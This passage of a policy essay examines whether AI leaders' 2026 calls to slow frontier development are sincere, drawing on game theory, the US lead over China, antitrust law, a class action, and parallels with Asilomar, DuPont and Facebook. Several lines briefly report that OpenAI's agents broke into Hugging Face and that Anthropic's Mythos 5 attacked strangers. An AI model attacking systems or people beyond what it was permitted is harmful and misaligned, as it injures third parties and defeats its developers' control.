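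This reasoning is too pessimistic if two companies racing are more dangerous than one. They probably are, since each could lose control of its own models and each pushes the other to hurry. In that case, a company that holds back reduces the danger somewhat even if its rival doesn't. But it may reduce the danger only a little and lose its whole business by doing so.

If leaders believe their own warnings, the stag hunt should fit their situation better than the other game does. Someone who thinks the next swarm of agents could take over the internet should not be eager to build it first while everyone else waits. But outsiders can't see how a chief executive ranks these outcomes, and someone who would gladly race alone also has good reason to sound afraid.

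### Why promises to slow down prove little

In a stag hunt, announcing that they will pace may not be enough to get companies to do it. Both companies pacing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. But in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann, a game theorist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, explained that even when an agreement has this property, the parties may learn nothing new about what they will do by agreeing to it.

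A company wants its rival to pace whether it plans to pace or race itself. If the rival paces instead of racing, a company that paces gets 3 instead of 0, and one that races gets 2 instead of 1. Either kind of company would therefore promise to pace and urge its rival to do the same, so the rival learns nothing about the company's plans from these statements.

In some stag hunts, players have no reason to lie about their plans. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the game so that catching a hare, the safe choice, gives the same reward whatever the other players do. Someone who has decided to catch a hare therefore gains nothing by persuading others to wait for the stag. AI companies do have a reason to lie, because a company that races will win more customers if its rivals are slow.

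Aumann's argument applies well to the endorsements of 12 September, because leaders who meant to keep racing could have posted them as easily as sincere leaders could. Altman or Musk may have been sincere, but their rivals could not safely slow down because of a post alone.

A promise is more believable if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how governments could make such promises about AI. One method, called "tying hands", is to arrange in advance to suffer for breaking the promise, for example by making it so publicly that breaking it would ruin the government's reputation. The paper identifies two weaknesses. The rewards of having powerful AI could outweigh the damage to a government's reputation, and a government that means well today may have different leaders or ambitions once it has the power. Both weaknesses apply to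 companies as well, and a sincere chief executive can be replaced within months.

A more direct solution is to let rivals see what a company actually does, which is the best argument for embedded evaluators. If evaluators reported that a company was racing, its rivals could respond before they fell too far behind, so it would be safer for them to start pacing. But evaluators can check a company's pace only against an agreed limit, and the September endorsements contained none. Accepting Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government would also provide better evidence than words, but a company that did so alone would get 0 in both games.

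### How far behind China democracies can afford to fall

Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, so he would let democracies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him giving two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they avoided disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones controlled by AI.

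The size of the lead therefore determines how long American companies can slow down without falling behind. Suppose they are four months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same rate. If the American companies drop to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts eight months. If they stop completely, they lose it in four.

They could slow down for longer if China advanced more slowly, which is one reason Amodei combines his call for restraint with demands for tougher measures against China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Anthropic had already argued, in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and that their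 advantage rests on computing power. Amodei's proposed measures would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the strategic motive is difficult to separate from the commercial one.

How much time the lead would provide is uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, puts the American lead in research at only a few months but estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company might have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. On that estimate, the American company could work at little more than half its top speed and still keep up. Parrack also warns that the lead could vanish overnight if China copied or stole American models.

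Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. About a month before Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg warned that slowing American releases by even a month could endanger American leadership (quoted in The Patriot Post's *AI*, 2026). With estimates this far apart, a leader could accept Amodei's limit in good faith and use it to justify almost any pace. Amodei seems to think there is room to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues in his November essay that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

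Bauschard doubts that the limit makes sense, because a country can have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and engineers to turn it into military power. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. The first objection is good, because to answer it Amodei would have to say which capabilities matter and how large a gap in them would be dangerous. The charge of contradiction is less fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei mentions the alignment risks of the Chinese projects before what they could do if they succeeded.

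The limit also makes a deal with China harder to reach. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to slow China's progress if it refuses. In the two-company game, each side gets 3 when both pace, but a country that is behind when it has to pace might value that outcome much less. China's commerce ministry reacted to Amodei's essay with hostility.

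According to The Patriot Post, Amodei says an international agreement must be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. That would be hard to achieve because the same AI system can have peaceful and military uses, whereas a nuclear warhead is plainly a weapon. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. But there has been some progress. In November, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

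### The companies' part in starting the race

Critics are suspicious because the people who say they are trapped in a race are the ones who started it. Altman and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015, when many of those involved worried that Google would dominate AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. All of them could argue that AI was coming anyway and that somebody more responsible should be near the front. But each new company made AI more certain to arrive and gave the existing companies another rival. Armstrong and his co-authors had found that, in their model, adding competitors can increase the danger.

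In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. When Amodei's essay appeared, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself.

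Amodei replies that the total risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Nobody can check the claim about total risk, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. His evidence is mostly about the good practices that Anthropic has spread, and he offers much less on how far it has brought forward the dangers he now wants to delay. There are also only about five frontier companies, so adding one is likely to matter a good deal.

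Amodei could be right that no company can slow down alone now, even if he is wrong about the past. A company that helped start the race would lose its place if it alone stopped, just as any other company would. Such a company's history is a good reason not to let it write the rules, but it is only weak evidence that the company doesn't want rules.

A more damaging objection comes from Amodei's own rule about China. If democracies can safely slow down by as much as their lead, so can a company that is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic seems to accept this to some extent, since it has delayed some of its own training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Slowing down may also set a company back less than the tables suggest. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks or months,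 and a steadier pace might have saved some of that time. The coordination argument explains why a leading company would not stop completely while others carried on, but it does not justify going as fast as possible.

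## The view that the calls seek rules that protect the leading companies

A slowdown that applied equally to every AI company would keep today's leaders in front. Sacks and other critics think the leading companies want this. They suspect the companies of seeking rules that large developers can easily afford to follow and small ones can't, or permission to agree among themselves how hard to compete. Economists have studied such behaviour for half a century. A company can engage in it without lying about the danger of AI.

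### How a company can gain from regulation

In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). This challenged the usual assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Companies want the state's help because the state can keep newcomers out by law. They often get it because each company has a lot to gain, while each customer loses too little to bother lobbying. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

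Regulators also depend on the industry's knowledge. Dickinson cites research finding that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and so turn to the companies for guidance. This dependence is especially strong in AI. Huamani reports that when Musk proposed that competitors review each other's models, he argued that officials without deep technical understanding would find it "quite difficult" to judge a release.

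Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a leading company's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its smaller rivals' cost. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $2, the leader makes $1 more on every customer it keeps. It can profit without driving anyone out of business and without first taking the losses of a price war.

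Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained in the same year why such rules attract respectable support. Some American states banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed them because their legal competitors could not sell it that day. The two groups did not have to cooperate or share any beliefs. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI and described the chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had an interest in the matter too.

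In Yandle's story, the Baptists who support a liquor law on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profit from it are different people, but one person can have both motives. Amodei could sincerely fear AI and also profit from rules on it.

### A rule that costs $50 million

Suppose a new rule makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $50 million in one quarter on tests, audits and paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the rule would cost it about 0.3% of its revenue. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that quarter would have to spend half of it.

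Amodei answered this objection in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. California's SB 53, an AI transparency law that Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. If the $50 million rule had the same threshold, the start-up would pay nothing.

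| Company | Revenue in the quarter | Share lost without an exemption | Share lost with an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Company just above the threshold | $130 million | 38% | 38% |
| Start-up | $100 million | 50% | 0% |

The exemption turns Anthropic's advantage over the start-up into a slight disadvantage. It doesn't help a company that has just grown too large to qualify, so companies near the limit have a reason to stay small or sell themselves to a larger rival. Lawmakers could avoid this by increasing the duties gradually with revenue.

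Newcomers that want to build frontier models might not qualify for an exemption. Amodei's June proposal would require tests of every model above a set amount of computing power, even if its developer had no revenue yet. But the cost of compliance probably wouldn't stop such a company. If it spent $2 billion on training a model, spending $50 million on compliance would add 2.5%.

High training costs protect the leaders without any help from government. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the most capable models are expensive to train and cheap to run, so the market for them tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. That gives the leaders less need for protective rules, though Vipra and Korinek also warn that the leaders may lobby to keep newcomers out. They suggest regulating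 the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with attention to prices, quality and equal access, which a company hoping to capture its regulator would not want.

### Open models and limits on speed

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have more to fear from safety rules than most start-ups do. OpenAI can monitor how people use ChatGPT and withdraw a faulty model, but Meta can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A rule that required recalls would therefore prevent even rich developers from releasing open-weight models. It would also hurt start-ups that built their products on free models, even if it exempted the start-ups themselves.

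The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic could reach the market. It describes restrictions on open models as the first pillar of Amodei's programme. Amodei responded to such charges in August, saying he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. There is a safety reason to treat open models differently, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. But restricting them would still help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, even if small developers were exempt.

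The effect of a speed limit on competition would depend on its design. If it applied only to models above a fixed level of capability, companies further behind could catch up, and the leading company would lose most. If it slowed every frontier company by the same proportion, the leading company would keep its place with less effort. The four AI leaders who endorsed pacing in September did not choose between these designs, so it is not yet clear from their statements which companies they expected to benefit.

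### What the accusers say

Sacks has made the charge of capture since at least October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. In a reply to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that harmed start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder traces the dispute to SB 53, which Anthropic was the only major AI company to support publicly before it passed.

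In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is second-hand and proves little. Sacks made a more substantial argument in the same exchange, saying that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that companies would have to wait for their models to be approved, and that China would not impose the same delays on its own companies.

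Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there must follow more rules than AI companies face at the federal level. He accepts that large chains find it easier to comply but thinks the rules leave customers better off. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because far more people can afford to open a sandwich shop than to train a frontier model.

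In September, Sacks attacked the companies mainly for wanting to coordinate. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* quotes him telling them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR, which Amodei had suggested as a supplier of embedded evaluators, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. If METR's independence is a concern, a government could choose the evaluators itself.

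In the same column, which he says Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, Erick Erickson argues that Amodei chose remedies that are convenient for his company. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb. Legal liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost a large company more. Erickson says Amodei never mentions liability in his essay. This is a good point about the essay, although courts can already hold AI companies liable for some harms.

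### Whether an antitrust waiver would license a cartel

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down, even for a good reason. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some kinds, most notably agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

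The safety argument might not help the companies in court. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to companies facing a catastrophic risk, but few company lawyers would want to test this, because a company that loses must pay three times the damages.

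Felstead also points out that a pause works only if companies commit to it, tell each other when it starts, check that everyone has stopped and punish those who haven't. Each of these steps makes the pause more credible but also helps to prove an illegal agreement. Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down by itself, since that breaks no competition law, but one that will slow down only if its rivals do is in a much weaker legal position.

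Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes Amodei as asking the government in September to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That goes much further than permission to discuss safety tests, because it would let companies decide together how quickly to improve their products, which is most of what a cartel would need.

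A slowdown could be profitable for AI companies. They spend enormous sums on computing power largely because their rivals do, and if they all agreed to spend less, they could sell their existing models for longer. *Why the AI industry wants to be saved from itself* (2026), an opinion article in Pakistan's Express Tribune, suggests that the leaders' finances had already forced them towards a slowdown, which they then presented as prudence.

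Still, such a cartel would have trouble surviving. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held back better models only to save money, customers could move to Meta or to Chinese developers, who were not part of the agreement. To stay profitable, the cartel would need a law that also bound those outsiders.

Whether a company prefers an antitrust exemption or a law is therefore evidence of its motives. If Congress ordered every frontier company to stop at a certain level of danger, Felstead notes, the companies would need hardly any exemption, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Companies that mainly wanted safety should be content with such a law, while those that mainly wanted a cartel should prefer an exemption, which would let them set the terms. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of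 companies that asked for both. His doubt seems premature, since Congress might take years to pass a law and a company could sincerely want to start talking to its competitors sooner. Amodei did propose legislation in November, which counts slightly in his favour.

Politicians have mostly refused the antitrust exemption, though some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

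For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies needed special protection to slow down together. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted the authorities to explain what the law allows. One said industries had long used safety as cover for standards that restricted competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more legal room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If so, they could share test results and safety methods now, and the lack of a waiver is a poor excuse for not doing so.

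### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country and argue that a slowdown would give customers less for their money. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

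The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Chris Lehane of OpenAI had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky.

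The lawsuit provides almost no evidence about the companies' motives. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. The companies could lose even if the September statements were entirely sincere. They could also win because the posts, which set no limit on anyone's speed, are too vague to count as an agreement.

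### Getting in before harsher laws

A company may also ask for regulation because it expects some anyway and wants a mild version. If it thinks Congress will otherwise create a powerful agency or ban certain models, it can benefit from proposing audits first, even if the audits harm no rival. Dickinson cites research that found social media companies had moderated their users' posts partly to forestall regulation. Gizmodo describes a similar success in the early 2020s, when technology companies lobbied state legislatures across the United States to pass privacy laws that the industry had approved.

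In September 2026, AI companies had good reason to expect harsher laws. Senator Bernie Sanders had just introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI, and in a Gallup survey cited in the Express Tribune article, 71% of Americans opposed new AI data centres in their own communities. Some of the leaders' proposals, such as Hassabis's industry-funded standards body, would leave the industry with considerable influence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed pacing and embedded evaluators but said "a handful of entities" must not control the effort. Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejecting President Trump's claim that AI needs no regulation but warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

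This motive probably explains some of what the companies propose, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's timing very well. Anthropic had already asked for testing rules in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged at the time that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A company trying to head off a strict law does not usually ask for one stricter than lawmakers have in mind. OpenAI turned towards slowing down later, after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which fits this explanation better.

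### Three earlier requests for restraint

In July 1974 eleven American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. The signatories included Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the techniques, and they followed the pause themselves from the start. Other researchers appear to have respected it until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

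The scientists had interests too. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Scientists later lobbied against bills in Congress that would have replaced the guidelines with stricter law, and none of the bills passed. Asilomar therefore helped researchers keep control of their field. But they had voluntarily stopped experiments they wanted to do, which is strong evidence that they meant what they said.

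DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, took much longer. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. It then spent years opposing regulation. In 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production. As late as March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a major scientific review found that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs.

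DuPont was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes, and some scholars think this is why it changed sides. Others put more weight on the new evidence and the near certainty of regulation. Whatever DuPont's reasons, the rules worked. Countries have eliminated almost all production of these chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. A regulator can use a company's selfish support if independent evidence shows that the rule is needed.

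Mark Zuckerberg's request in March 2019 was the emptiest of these examples. A year after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data, he wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. In 2021 he proposed that Congress protect platforms from some lawsuits only if they had adequate systems for finding illegal posts. Critics replied that Facebook already had such systems and that smaller rivals would have to build them, although Zuckerberg had suggested adjusting the standard to a platform's size. In the five years after his article, Congress passed none of the broad laws he described, and Facebook kept its business model. He could reasonably blame Congress, but he had given up almost nothing by asking for the laws.

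These cases differ in how much each party gave up before a law required it. The scientists stopped first and negotiated afterwards. DuPont gave up a profitable product once it expected to have a replacement, and Facebook gave up very little. Like the scientists, the AI leaders warned about their own invention, but most of what they offered in September depended on rivals or governments acting too. They also have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did, and no obvious substitute to sell in place of frontier AI.

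### Powerful opponents and useful rules

Meta and Nvidia oppose the calls, though they should want safety rules if such rules protected large companies in general. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, so it could pay for audits as easily as Anthropic could. Trump has also asked why industry leaders would want rules that, if strongly applied, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He and Sacks can't both be right about the same rules, because a law that bankrupted Anthropic would not protect it.

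The opposition of Meta and Nvidia weakens the simplest version of the charge, that big companies are working together against small ones. It is weaker evidence against the theory of raising rivals' costs, in which some companies gain at the expense of others. Meta has open models to protect, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to develop AI faster. Both would probably lose from a slowdown that Anthropic could tolerate, so their objections are no better a guide to the public interest than Anthropic's support.

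Sacks's inference from benefit to motive has a more basic flaw. A rule can benefit a company and still address a real danger, as a law requiring smoke alarms does for the companies that make them. A leader's support for a rule is good evidence of sincerity only if the rule would hurt the leader's own company, since insincere leaders would then be less likely to back it. Suppose that sincere and insincere leaders are equally common, and that 90% of each group would back a rule that helps their own company. A leader's support for that rule leaves the chance that the leader is sincere at 50%. If the rule would hurt the company, perhaps 60% of sincere leaders and 10% of insincere ones would back it, and a leader's support would raise the chance to about 86%.

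By this standard, Anthropic's support for exempting small developers is mild evidence of sincerity, because it gives up the easiest way to burden them. Its demand that Washington keep advanced chips from China is not evidence of sincerity, because that would also handicap Anthropic's competitors.

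## The view that warnings promote the product or divert attention from present harms

A frightening warning could help an AI company even if no government ever acted on it. Some critics think it advertises the product, because customers and investors who hear that a product is dangerous conclude that it must be powerful. Others think it makes people worry about extinction and pay less attention to harms these critics blame on AI today, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and copyright infringement. Critics often make both claims, but either could be true without the other.

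### How "dangerous" can advertise "powerful"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, has complained of "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. If a salesman promises that a chatbot will soon do every office job, a critic who warns that it will soon destroy every office job accepts the salesman's claim about what the chatbot can do, and may spread it to people who distrust salesmen. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an episode about Vinsel's essay on the subject, describes talk of ruinous technologies as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

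Vinsel's own complaint is mainly about critics. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of a later essay, he objects that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study newly hyped inventions that few people use yet. The charge of salesmanship is instead aimed at the chief executives of AI companies, who know more about their products and usually have a large stake in their success.

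In 2023 a sceptic could say that the companies selling AI had invented the danger. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records that some critics dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" and fears about them as "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. This view became much harder to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a real danger can still be good for sales, just as a locksmith who opens your front door in ten seconds may well persuade you to hire him.

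The promotion argument explains warnings about how powerful a model is better than it explains admissions that a company failed to control one. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws was a threat to banks, but it also gave them a reason to want the model. Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5 had attacked strangers is a terrible advertisement, because a business about to give an AI agent access to its accounts wants one that is capable and does what it is told.

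Investors may care less about today's faults, because they are buying a share of future profits. Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic will be worth $5 trillion if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects and $500 billion if it doesn't. If the investor gives the first outcome a 20% chance, the company is worth $1.4 trillion on average. If a warning raises that chance to 25%, the average rises to about $1.6 trillion. But the warning might also persuade the investor that governments would restrict such powerful AI, so that the company would be worth only $4 trillion if Amodei is right. The average would then be $1.375 trillion, slightly less than before the warning.

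Fear of a whole industry can also help one company in it. In the 1950s, as Americans learned that smoking caused cancer, the tobacco company Lorillard advertised the filter on its Kent cigarettes as a health protection and profited from a fear that was bad for cigarettes in general. Anthropic could gain in the same way because it sells itself as the careful AI company. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that a large majority of AI users support a slowdown and say it would help build trust in the models. People do not always buy what they tell pollsters they want, but this version of the promotion argument is more plausible than the idea that the prospect of extinction itself appeals to customers.

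### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Shareholders usually dislike delays, so the rise may look like proof that sounding worried benefits a company financially.

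The opening price, however, reflected everything investors had learned since Friday. Over the weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown, but an investor who believed them might have paid more for the shares whatever Amodei wrote. Besides announcing the delay in his post, Amodei also proposed new laws, rejected a complete pause and wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Any of these could have reassured shareholders.

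Economists try to isolate the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They use past prices, usually from several months, to estimate how the share moves with the market. They subtract that expected movement from the share's actual movement on the day of the news and check whether the remainder is unusually large. Ideally, they average the results of many similar announcements, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

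Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish how much they normally move. If their daily movements followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, which would not be strange for a newly listed company, they would rise or fall by at least 7% on about one day in six without any special cause. Anthropic also changed its plans in the November announcement, in addition to giving a warning. A better test would use many days on which a leader described a new danger and the company did nothing else of interest to investors.

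### The diversion argument, premise by premise

The pause letter of March 2023 brought the diversion argument to wide attention. Critics said its signatories gave too much weight to speculative dangers and too little to harms the industry was already causing. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bristow and colleagues describe researchers in AI ethics who believe that talk of extinction has diverted regulators, academics and funders, and has even helped harmful companies recruit. Some add that powerful people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them.

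Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from articles and interviews. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is not entirely neutral. Its version of the argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
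2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than the warnings, because it attracted investment and caused worry at the same time. They are probably right about the main cause. Warnings could still have contributed, but neither side has supplied the evidence needed to tell how much.

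Swoboda and colleagues attribute executives' prominence in AI debates to their money and existing power. They point out that tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and usually played down the risks of their products. This comparison somewhat favors the AI leaders, since a company that wants to be left alone does not normally announce that its product might kill everyone. The part about self-regulation is also weaker now that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all asked for regulation.

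The claim that companies steer discussion towards future risks looks stronger now than it did in January 2025, because the compulsory tests that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would not cover bias, job loss or copyright. Swoboda and colleagues dispute the claim by citing Google's reaction when its Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024. Google's chief executive called the pictures "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature, but one company's response is weak evidence about the industry.

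Swoboda and colleagues cite California as evidence that politicians have not been distracted from present harms. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from large models. California has since adopted SB 53, which is largely about such risks, and this weakens the example. But to show that legislators had been distracted, a critic would also have to find a bill on present harms that they neglected because of their attention to catastrophic risks.

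The second premise, which assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, needs the most evidence. People who start worrying about AI for one reason may find others. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this point in its title. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics, as measured by web searches, had grown or held steady while talk of extinction spread, and that organisations working on AI ethics were still getting funding. This is some evidence against the premise, but interest and funding might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

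Even a sound version of the argument would show only that the warnings distract people, which leaders could do by accident. Companies can also deflect criticism by emphasising present harms. When Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, he said that the current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta stood to lose from rules based on those predictions, so its concern for present harms is as open to suspicion as Anthropic's concern for future ones.

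### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

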